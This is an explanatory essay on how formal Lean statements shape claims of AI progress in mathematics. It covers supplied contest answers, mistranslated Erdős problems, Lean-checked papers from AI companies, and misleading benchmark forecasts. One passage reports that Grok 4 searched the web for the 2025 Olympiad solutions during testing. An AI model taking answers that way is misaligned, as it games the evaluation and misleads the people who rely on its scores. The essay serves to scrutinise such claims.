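| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 of 6 |
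| Seed-Prover, 2025 | Human experts | Seed1.6-Thinking | 4 of 6 by the deadline, a fifth later |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Harmonic's team | A language model with programming tools | 5 of 6 |

AlphaProof's translators left a blank for the candidate answers, but ByteDance's model generated its candidates before the experts translated the problems, so the experts could write a candidate straight into the theorem. That is legitimate if they used whatever the model proposed, but if they chose among several candidates, their choice could have been a hint. Neither company's paper gives the number of candidates or explains how the final one was chosen.

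Aristotle can also try to prove the opposite of each individual goal in its search, so it can abandon a line of attack that depends on a false claim. Harmonic's team says people formalised only the problems. Aristotle itself formalised the many intermediate results in its proofs.

The two companies made separate translations, although Myers had published Lean versions of the problems during the contest and urged entrants to use them or agree on another common set. He wrote that those who did not would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". Numina was the only group that had publicly said by then that it would compete, and Rute doubted that it would use Myers's versions.

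Problem 1 is about lines that pass through points of a grid. A translator can place the lines in the ordinary plane or describe them with whole numbers alone, and Ralph Furman wondered in the same thread whether one form would be easier to solve. Aristotle solved the problem, while Seed-Prover finished its proof only after the deadline of 18 July. Their separate translations may explain part of that difference.

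The organisers may have had a common version in mind. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI's Noam Brown recalled that the Olympiad had emailed the company about two months earlier to ask whether it would take part in a formal version in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

A system that works in ordinary language may find the answer online, even though no translator gives it one. Furman reported that Grok 4, a model from xAI, openly searched the web for the 2025 problems and their solutions. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes a test on the 2026 problems in which the testers told the models not to use the internet, checked the records of each run for browsing, and gave Lean solutions only to the graders.

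### What would settle the question

A sentence beside each theorem explaining where the answer came from would have prevented most of the confusion in 2024. To check such a sentence, a reader needs more:

- The Lean file exactly as the system received it, with its blanks. Anyone could then compare it with the finished file and see what had changed.
- The candidate answers, the name of the model that produced them, the prompt, and a record of any choice that a person made.
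- The statements of the problems that the system failed to solve. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a faulty translation made one of them impossible.

Two months after the Olympiad, Google DeepMind had not released the third item. When a user asked for the Lean versions of Problems 3 and 5, Wieser replied that they existed but that publishing them would add little to the versions other people had written. Other people's versions can't show whether AlphaProof's own statements were correct.

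Developers have a reason to withhold some material, because published solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Wieser said the team had released its Putnam proofs only as a PDF, not as plain text, for this reason. The concern is much weaker for a statement whose answer is still blank, since it reveals no more than the contest paper does.

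## Can a formal statement make an open problem easier?

A translator can make an open problem easier by stating a weaker problem than the one mathematicians care about, even though nobody knows the answer and so it cannot be leaked. This matters more than it does in a contest benchmark, where the prover gains an undeserved point, because a prover that solves a weakened open problem may appear to have made a discovery.

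### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Problem 124 is about sums of powers of some whole numbers, called the bases. Each base is at least 3, and the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

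The difficulty depends on whether the number 1, the zeroth power of every base, may appear in the sum. A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excludes it and requires that the bases have no common factor. Erdős also posed the problem in two collections published in 1997, without these restrictions. If 1 is allowed, the proof is short:

1. List the powers of all the bases in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
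2. Let *N* be the next power on the list. For each base *d*, the powers already listed are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on, stopping just before some power *d*<sup>*e*</sup> that is at least *N*. They add up to (*d*<sup>*e*</sup> − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
3. Add these totals over all the bases. Since the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, the powers already listed add up to at least *N* − 1.
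4. If the powers already listed can make every number up to their total, including *N* therefore extends the range without leaving a gap. Starting from 1, this eventually reaches every whole number.

Without the 1s, the total in step 3 drops by 1 for each base, and the argument no longer rules out gaps. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, no sum equals 5 or 6. Gaps among small numbers don't matter, but a proof has to show that the gaps eventually stop.

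In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, using the Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures*. Aristotle returned a proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on the Lean community's chat server in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Within the hour, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was right. He added that the solution was very short, which would be unlikely for most interesting problems.

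Bloom answered about two hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question. But the question was the easier of the two versions, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one from 1996. Bloom thought the easier version was about as hard as a contest problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before. He speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, and Bloom took this omission as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

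According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis. The translator's mistake was harmless because Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis. The important gap was already in the English, so finding it required knowing about the 1996 paper, not just comparing the Lean with the 1997 wording.

### How *Formal Conjectures* handles unknown answers

*Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are solved research problems. The rest are simpler supporting statements, many of them tests of definitions. Erdős's problems make up 45% of the collection.

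As in PutnamBench, a problem that asks for a number or another object has separate placeholders for the answer and the proof. The answer's placeholder has a fixed type, so the answer cannot change the question. If a theorem asked for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying a type, a prover could correctly answer with either the rational number 1 or the natural number 0, because Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 when it divides natural numbers. A person or a capable AI system still has to reject answers that only restate the question.

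For a yes-or-no question, the translator states the claim, and a prover may prove either the claim or its negation. The choice of which one to write down doesn't reveal the answer, because the translator doesn't know which is true.

### The 291 corrections

The maintainers have corrected 291 mistranslations and sorted them by cause: the translator mistranslated a clear English statement, the English statement left something unstated, or the English statement was wrong.

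| Origin | Type | Corrected | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48% | Fixing a graph's vertices before asking whether a suitable graph exists |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35% | Requiring all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, including the zeros above its degree |
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3% | Misplacing a bracket |
| Unstated detail | Implicit convention | 23 | 8% | Omitting "for large enough *N*", which the source takes for granted |
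| Faulty source | Reporting | 15 | 5% | Writing "exactly" where an earlier paper has "at most" |
| Faulty source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% | Omitting an upper limit in Erdős problem 728 |

A misrepresentation changes the content of the problem, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. A semantic error comes from overlooking how Lean represents a type or an operation. Translators caused 87% of the corrected errors, but their share of all errors may be lower, because a Lean expert can fix a misplaced bracket without help but may need a specialist in the subject to recognise a mistake in the source.

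A separate audit gives some idea of how often errors make a problem easier, which these figures don't show. It checked 100 statements drawn at random from the parts of the collection that are not open problems, and found 14 unfaithful. Three of the 14 weakened the intended claim, four were impossible to prove, and the other seven were at least as hard as the original.

Even at a rate of 3%, weakened statements can make up a large share of a prover's apparent discoveries, because they are the ones it is most likely to solve. Suppose 3 of 100 open problems have weakened statements, and a prover solves all three and three of the faithful ones. Half of its apparent discoveries would then be spurious. The maintainers therefore inspect the statement by hand whenever a prover settles an open problem.

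### Provers as proofreaders

Google DeepMind uses this effect by regularly running AlphaProof and other provers on the collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. Most of the results expose faulty statements. The maintainers then correct the Lean statement, and if the English wording was also wrong, they report the error to the source. Bloom regularly revises the wording on his website in response.

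*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a stronger system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The system also found several mistranslations.

The method misses weakened statements that are still too hard for the provers. Contributors therefore also write small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. If a prover disproves an easy special case, the definition is probably wrong.

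### Erdős problem 728, before and after

Here is an early Lean statement of problem 728, slightly simplified and with its conditions rearranged. An exclamation mark means factorial, and `∣` means "divides".

```
theorem erdos_728_before :
  ∀ ε C : ℝ, ε > 0 → C > 0 → ∃ n a b : ℕ,
    n ≥ 1 ∧ a > ε * n ∧ b > ε * n ∧
    n + C * Real.log n < a + b ∧
    b ! * a ! ∣ (a + b - n)! * n ! :=
sorry
```

The problem asks for numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* + *b* larger than *n* by more than *C* log *n*. As written, it has a trivial solution. Let *n* = 1, *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* + 1, where *m* is any whole number larger than ε. Since log 1 is 0, the condition with the logarithm only requires 2*m* + 1 to be more than 1. The divisibility condition requires the following quotient to be a whole number:

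$$\frac{(2m)!}{m!\,(m+1)!}$$

This is the formula for the Catalan numbers, which are always whole. For *m* = 3, it gives 720/144 = 5.

The corrected statement considers only small values of ε and adds an upper limit. For every *C*′ greater than *C*, the numbers must also satisfy

$$a + b < n + C' \log n$$

With *n* = 1, this would require 2*m* + 1 to be less than 1, so the trivial solution fails. The limit was missing by mistake from the English source, which the translator had copied faithfully.

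In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. That description depends on a human judgement about what Erdős meant to ask.

Choosing problems carefully reduces the risk that a solution is trivial. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 problems in Lean. Bloom picked the open Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre. Epoch AI requires a complete Lean proof or disproof, so a system that solves a problem informally can still fail the test.

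### What "checked in Lean" means

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully or partly solved 372 longstanding open problems. Many of the papers come with Lean code. A computer can check whether the code proves the formal theorem, but a person has to judge whether that theorem is the one OpenAI announced.

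Buzzard explains how to approach such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. His first test is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. One of his examples, with the variables renamed, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would prevent anyone from proving the statement, but one that weakened it would not.

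The next test is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers should also run the checks for leftover placeholders and extra axioms.

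OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture fails the first test. Multiplicity is a number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. The conjecture, open since 1960, is that this number cannot fall when one passes to a larger algebraic structure in a certain well-behaved way. The paper claims a proof with no restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Even if the code passes every other test, readers must still check the step from the corollary to the full conjecture in the traditional way.

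Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results that come with Lean code. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the main theorems, and suspects the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. For many of the other papers, nobody has yet carried out all the tests, although he has no reason to expect failures. The release also shows why Lean is useful, since OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

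Comparing statements gets harder as the mathematics becomes more advanced. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 crucial lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and unprovable. But a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed, because adding entries to the list makes it easier to prove the list complete.

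In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. These are objections to treating verification as a substitute for understanding, not reasons to think that any particular theorem is false.

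### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for proving any one of four statements about them, labelled A to D. According to A and B, a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. According to C and D, the equations have no solution that stays smooth for ever for some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. This satisfies the prize's wording, but does not settle whether a smooth flow always stays smooth without an outside force.

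*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, then spent another 17 formalising and checking the result in Lean. The release included a 166-page manuscript.

The Lean statement gives little reason for concern because OpenAI took it from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. Nobody could have shaped that statement to suit OpenAI's proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts the result among the theorems that people have formalised.

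Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not verify the manuscript's proof, because the two differ. They illustrate the problem with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and returned a valid proof, so Lean's acceptance did not show that the original proof was correct.

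Their first example from the Navier–Stokes manuscript is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of a function's derivatives using the derivatives of another function, *F*. To control the first *m* derivatives, the manuscript uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. The difference arises in an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. The manuscript makes the terms shrink like the inverse third power of the pair's distance from zero, which is enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative.

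In the second example, OpenAI bounds the effect of pressure to show that two solutions must be identical. The manuscript's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof of the bound also uses a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues therefore object to the mismatch between the written and formal arguments, not to the theorem. They write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6, because Lean has not confirmed the written version, which has four extra derivatives. To rely on that version, the mathematician needs ordinary peer review or a separate formal proof.

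Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. No method can therefore always work, but one might still work on most papers. The two examples don't show how common mismatches are in the manuscript. Finding these two may not have taken long, because GPT-6 Astra identified each in just over three minutes when given the lemma or bound to examine.

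To verify the manuscript itself, a system would have to translate every definition and lemma faithfully, not just the final theorem. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that attempts this. The system starts from a paper's PDF, maps which results depend on which, and assigns AI agents to translate the statements, check their meaning and write the proofs. The developers tried it on 20 papers about optimisation.

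### HumanLean

A group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich has built a system, HumanLean, to make formal proofs easier to compare with the papers they accompany. In a short news report, *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, Cole (2026) writes that the group found inconsistencies across publications from OpenAI and Axiom, and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the paper described one method and the code used another. HumanLean makes the code easier to read by showing the assumptions and outside results that the code relies on.

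In Buzzard's 38 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, so the announced result has no formal proof. Cole describes them as further instances of "the same problem", but when only the method differs, Lean has still verified the announced result. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, draws this distinction in Cole's report. He calls mistakes in stating problems "serious" and is less concerned about differences in the argument, because the theorem has still been verified. He also questions whether adding another AI tool is the solution.

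Vechev's group tested HumanLean by formalising nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches. The result is encouraging, but nine papers are too few to show that mismatches are rare. A system that produced a mismatch in one paper out of four would still have about an 8% chance of producing none in nine papers.

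## How does a leaked answer mislead a forecast?

A forecaster who extrapolates from past scores assumes that they all measure the same skill. But the skill measured depends on whether the AI systems were given the answers, so a forecaster who confuses the two kinds of score can misjudge both how capable the systems are and how fast they are improving.

### A two-factor model

Let *f* be the share of problems whose answer a system finds, and *p* the share it can prove once it has the answer. In the simplest model, the answer-given score is *p* and the answer-withheld score *w* is the product:

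$$w = f \times p$$

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that *f* and *p* both rise steadily over two years.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers found (*f*) | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Score with answers given (*p*) | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Score with answers withheld (*w*) | 3% | 21% | 54% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Gap as a share of the answer-given score | 70% | 40% | 10% |

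Leaked answers make an ability appear earlier. The system scores 10% at the start when given the answers, but takes about six months to reach that score when they are withheld. The leak also makes growth look slower, because the score rises sixfold with the answers given and eighteenfold without them.

Switching to answer-withheld scores only partly solves the forecaster's problem. These scores rise by 18 points in the first year and 33 in the second, so a straight line through the first year's results predicts 39% at the end of the second year, but the actual score is 54%. Forecasting *f* and *p* separately and multiplying the two forecasts gives the correct score here.

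Once a system finds nearly every answer, it scores nearly the same whether or not the answers are given. Experiments by Liu and colleagues on the test half of miniF2F fit this pattern. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 122 problems with the answers given and 107 when a small language model had to find them. The stronger Goedel-Prover-V2, paired with a larger language model, solved 215 and 201. The gap was 15 problems in the first case and 14 in the second, but it fell from 12% to 7% of the score with answers given. Repairs to some of the problem statements account for part of each gap.

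### When the two skills are correlated

The product is exact only if finding and proving are independent, so that a system is as likely to prove the problems whose answers it finds as the ones whose answers it misses. In general,

$$w = fp + c$$

where *c* is the covariance between finding and proving across the problems. It is positive if the same problems tend to be easy in both respects. Suppose that a system finds 60% of the answers and proves 20% of the theorems in the easier half of a benchmark, and manages neither in the other half. Its averages are still 30% and 10%, but its answer-withheld score is 6%, twice the product.

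The covariance can also be negative. If the system finds answers only in one half and proves theorems only in the other, the averages could be the same and *w* would be zero. Real contests contain both kinds of problem. The answer to the Putnam question about denominators is easy to guess but hard to prove, while the maximum of *a*²*b* is harder to find than to verify.

Whatever the correlation, the gap between the two scores cannot exceed 1 − *f*, the share of answers the system misses. In the invented example, *w* could be from 0 to 10% at the start and from 50% to 60% at the end. This limit assumes that a system proves its own answers as well as it would prove supplied ones. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved its own answers less well when it had to fill in the answer and the proof at once.

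Finding more answers helps little if the prover is weak. With self-checks, Liu and colleagues' system found 28 more PutnamBench answers and proved 19 of these problems instead of 15. At the earlier rate of proof, 28 more answers would have led to one or two more proofs, so some of the rise may be luck. On FIMO, the system found 43 of 70 answers with the checks, up from 38, but still proved none of the problems.

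### Broken trends and false ceilings

A chart that joins scores from different editions of a benchmark can hide progress. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 73.4% on the original test half of miniF2F, and the small version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 72.5% on the competition edition. Plotted as one series, these scores make progress appear to have stopped. On either edition alone, the small Goedel-Prover-V2 leads by more than 8 points.

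Joining the forms in the opposite order exaggerates progress. In the invented example, a forecaster who compared the answer-withheld score of 3% with the next year's answer-given score of 35% would see nearly twelvefold growth instead of sevenfold. Subtracting the same number of points from every answer-given score would not fix a mixed series, because the miniF2F repairs alone lowered some provers' scores by about 5 points and others' by nearly 10. The older provers therefore have to be rerun on the newer edition.

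Unprovable statements cause a different error. The original test half of miniF2F contained 13 impossible statements, which capped legitimate scores at 94.7%. A forecaster who saw scores level off just below 95% might conclude that the technology had reached its limit. A question about when a prover would reach 95% could never legitimately resolve yes, because that takes 232 solved problems and only 231 were provable. Dividing by the number of provable statements is fairer, and it raises Goedel-Prover-V2's score for its 200 solved problems from 82% to 87%.

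### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano published in February 2022, sets out the terms of their bet. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The AI had to exist before the contest and follow the time limits and similar rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for AI systems.

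Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and wrote a rule for identifying it in advance. The rule selects Problem 6, but switches to Problem 3 if Problem 6 is geometry, or if Problem 3 is combinatorics and Problem 6 is algebra. In 2024 it selects Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve, although AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which contestants found hardest.

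According to Christiano, a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI capability, might go from 30% to 50%. He would also take the result as a sign that his error bars were generally too narrow.

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept score in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. If no AI won, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. A bronze or silver medal would not have led to either update, because Christiano considered that much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

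A gold medal won with supplied answers would also have been an easier achievement, but neither man had recorded a probability for it, so nobody could have calculated how much credit each deserved. The date of a win also affects how strong the evidence is. One commenter on the post would have updated more on a win in 2022 than on one in 2025. A leak that makes an achievement appear to come earlier therefore makes it look like stronger evidence than it is.

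A translator can help an AI without giving away the answer. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought existing programs could already solve most Olympiad geometry problems. The commenter saw turning the text into algebra as the main difficulty, and a human translator would do that for the AI.

### The argument over supplied answers

The 2022 terms of the bet did not mention answers. The issue came up in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard. The bet was about gold, so this result could not settle it, but a commenter on LessWrong asked how a similar bet on silver would have resolved. The commenter thought the result should not count, mainly because people had supplied the answers. They thought the time limit was a poor reason to reject it, since the work could run in parallel.

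People had not given AlphaProof the answers, so the only remaining objection was the time limit. That objection was serious because some solutions took up to three days, and another commenter would have rejected the result for that reason alone. Traders on Manifold also asked about the time limit, and about whether problems that people had translated should count.

Christiano settled these points before the 2025 contest in a comment on Manifold's market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that developers could translate the problems into any formal language, provided the translation would not meaningfully help a human contestant. If a problem asked for an answer, the AI had to produce it. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. A company could not make a hundred attempts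 and report the one that won gold, but if a hundred companies each made one attempt, a single success would be enough.

Christiano doubted that the rules on translation would come up, and they did not. According to OpenAI's July 2025 announcement, reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, working in two 4.5-hour sessions. Google also announced a gold medal. The Manifold market later resolved yes, and a comment on Christiano's original post reports that he confirmed the result.

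The deadline had been ambiguous until then. Christiano's prediction was about an AI built before the contest, but Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

Even a result that clearly meets a forecast's terms may not be very informative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the gold-medal systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. The medal therefore revealed little about how much the systems had improved.

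### What the questions left out

Under the proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof that the kernel can check within ten minutes. It gets the same time as a human contestant, earns no partial credit and cannot use the internet. Its developers must release it as open source before the contest. The rules do not specify whether the Lean statement may contain the answer.

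The Grand Challenge's organisers wanted to avoid arguments over marking by having the proof assistant's kernel check solutions. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, questioned how judges could then explain why a solution deserved a medal. Daniel Selsam replied for the organisers that the rules were "very much up for debate". But a contest that withholds answers needs a judge to reject submissions that merely restate the question. The checker in Compfiles, a collection of formal contest problems, prints each submitted answer for a person to assess, and its developers intended it as a possible grader for the Grand Challenge.

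In *Is this happening in 2020*, Rute (2020) asked whether an AI would ever have to supply an object as well as a proof. The question was still open in July 2025, when a newcomer to Myers's thread asked whether a winning system had to find the answers itself. Rute replied that "there aren't exactly rules here", but that AlphaProof had set a standard and people would quickly criticise a system that fell short of it.

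Several forecasting questions also lacked a rule about supplied answers. One was Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, about the 2025 contest, which allowed formal or ordinary-language problems and set a time limit. A developer could have written the answers into the Lean statements and still argued that the question should resolve yes.

Other questions depended on who would announce the result. A contract on the betting site Polymarket, recorded on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, was a bet on whether any AI would win gold by the end of that year. It was to be settled using the Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a separate prize competition, rather than the Olympiad itself or the companies. Although OpenAI and Google had both announced gold-medal scores, the latest trades on the page priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.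 The page does not give the final resolution, but traders clearly expected "No", even though Manifold counted the event in the contract's title as having happened. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee, along with XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the prize.

The forecasting site Metaculus set a different condition in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). The winning system must be open-source, so the closed models from OpenAI and Google could not settle the question. Forecasters on the page estimated August 2026, more than a year after those models won gold. A reader who saw only the date could mistake a forecast about open-source AI for one about what any AI can do.

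### Forecasts made in 2026

Leaked answers have little effect on forecasts based on recent Olympiad results, because the leading systems now get the same exam papers as contestants and write in ordinary language. The possible distortion in formal scores has also shrunk. GPT-5.4 found 88% of the Putnam answers, so supplying them could raise a comparable system's score on those problems by at most about 12 percentage points, provided that it proves the answers it finds as well as those it is given. A forecaster who fits a trend to formal scores from 2021 onwards still has to correct the earlier scores.

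Open problems have no known answer to leak, but a forecast about one can still depend on the problem's wording. A count of solved Erdős problems that included the easy version of problem 124 would exaggerate the rate of discovery. A question about whether AI would "solve Navier–Stokes" could resolve either way because OpenAI's proof meets the wording of the prize but doesn't settle whether smooth flows stay smooth without an outside force.

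### What a question should specify

Each condition in this table would prevent one of the problems above.

| The question should specify | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI must find the answers, and who judges them | The Grand Challenge left this open for six years |
| Who writes the formal statements, and which edition counts | Scores from different editions of miniF2F can hide progress |
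| What happens if a statement is faulty | No prover could reach 95% on the original miniF2F test half |
| Time limits and the number of attempts | AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem |
| When the system must be complete, and whether it must be open source | The two sides of the 2022 bet described different deadlines |
| Who decides the outcome, and what happens if they make no announcement | Manifold and Polymarket traders reached opposite conclusions about 2025 |

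Christiano's test, that a translation should not help a human contestant, is a good rule against leaks. It needs a companion rule against translations that add work, because even an impossible statement would pass his test. If all entrants used one public Lean translation, as Myers proposes, people could check it for both kinds of fault before anyone knows who has won.

Help can also come from the prompt. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* covered only models available before the contest, but a user could still write a prompt after seeing the solutions. The question's creator therefore proposed testing exactly the same models and prompting strategy on the 2026 problems. If they won gold on the 2025 problems and then won gold or came close on the 2026 ones, the creator would admit the error and pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would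 have won.
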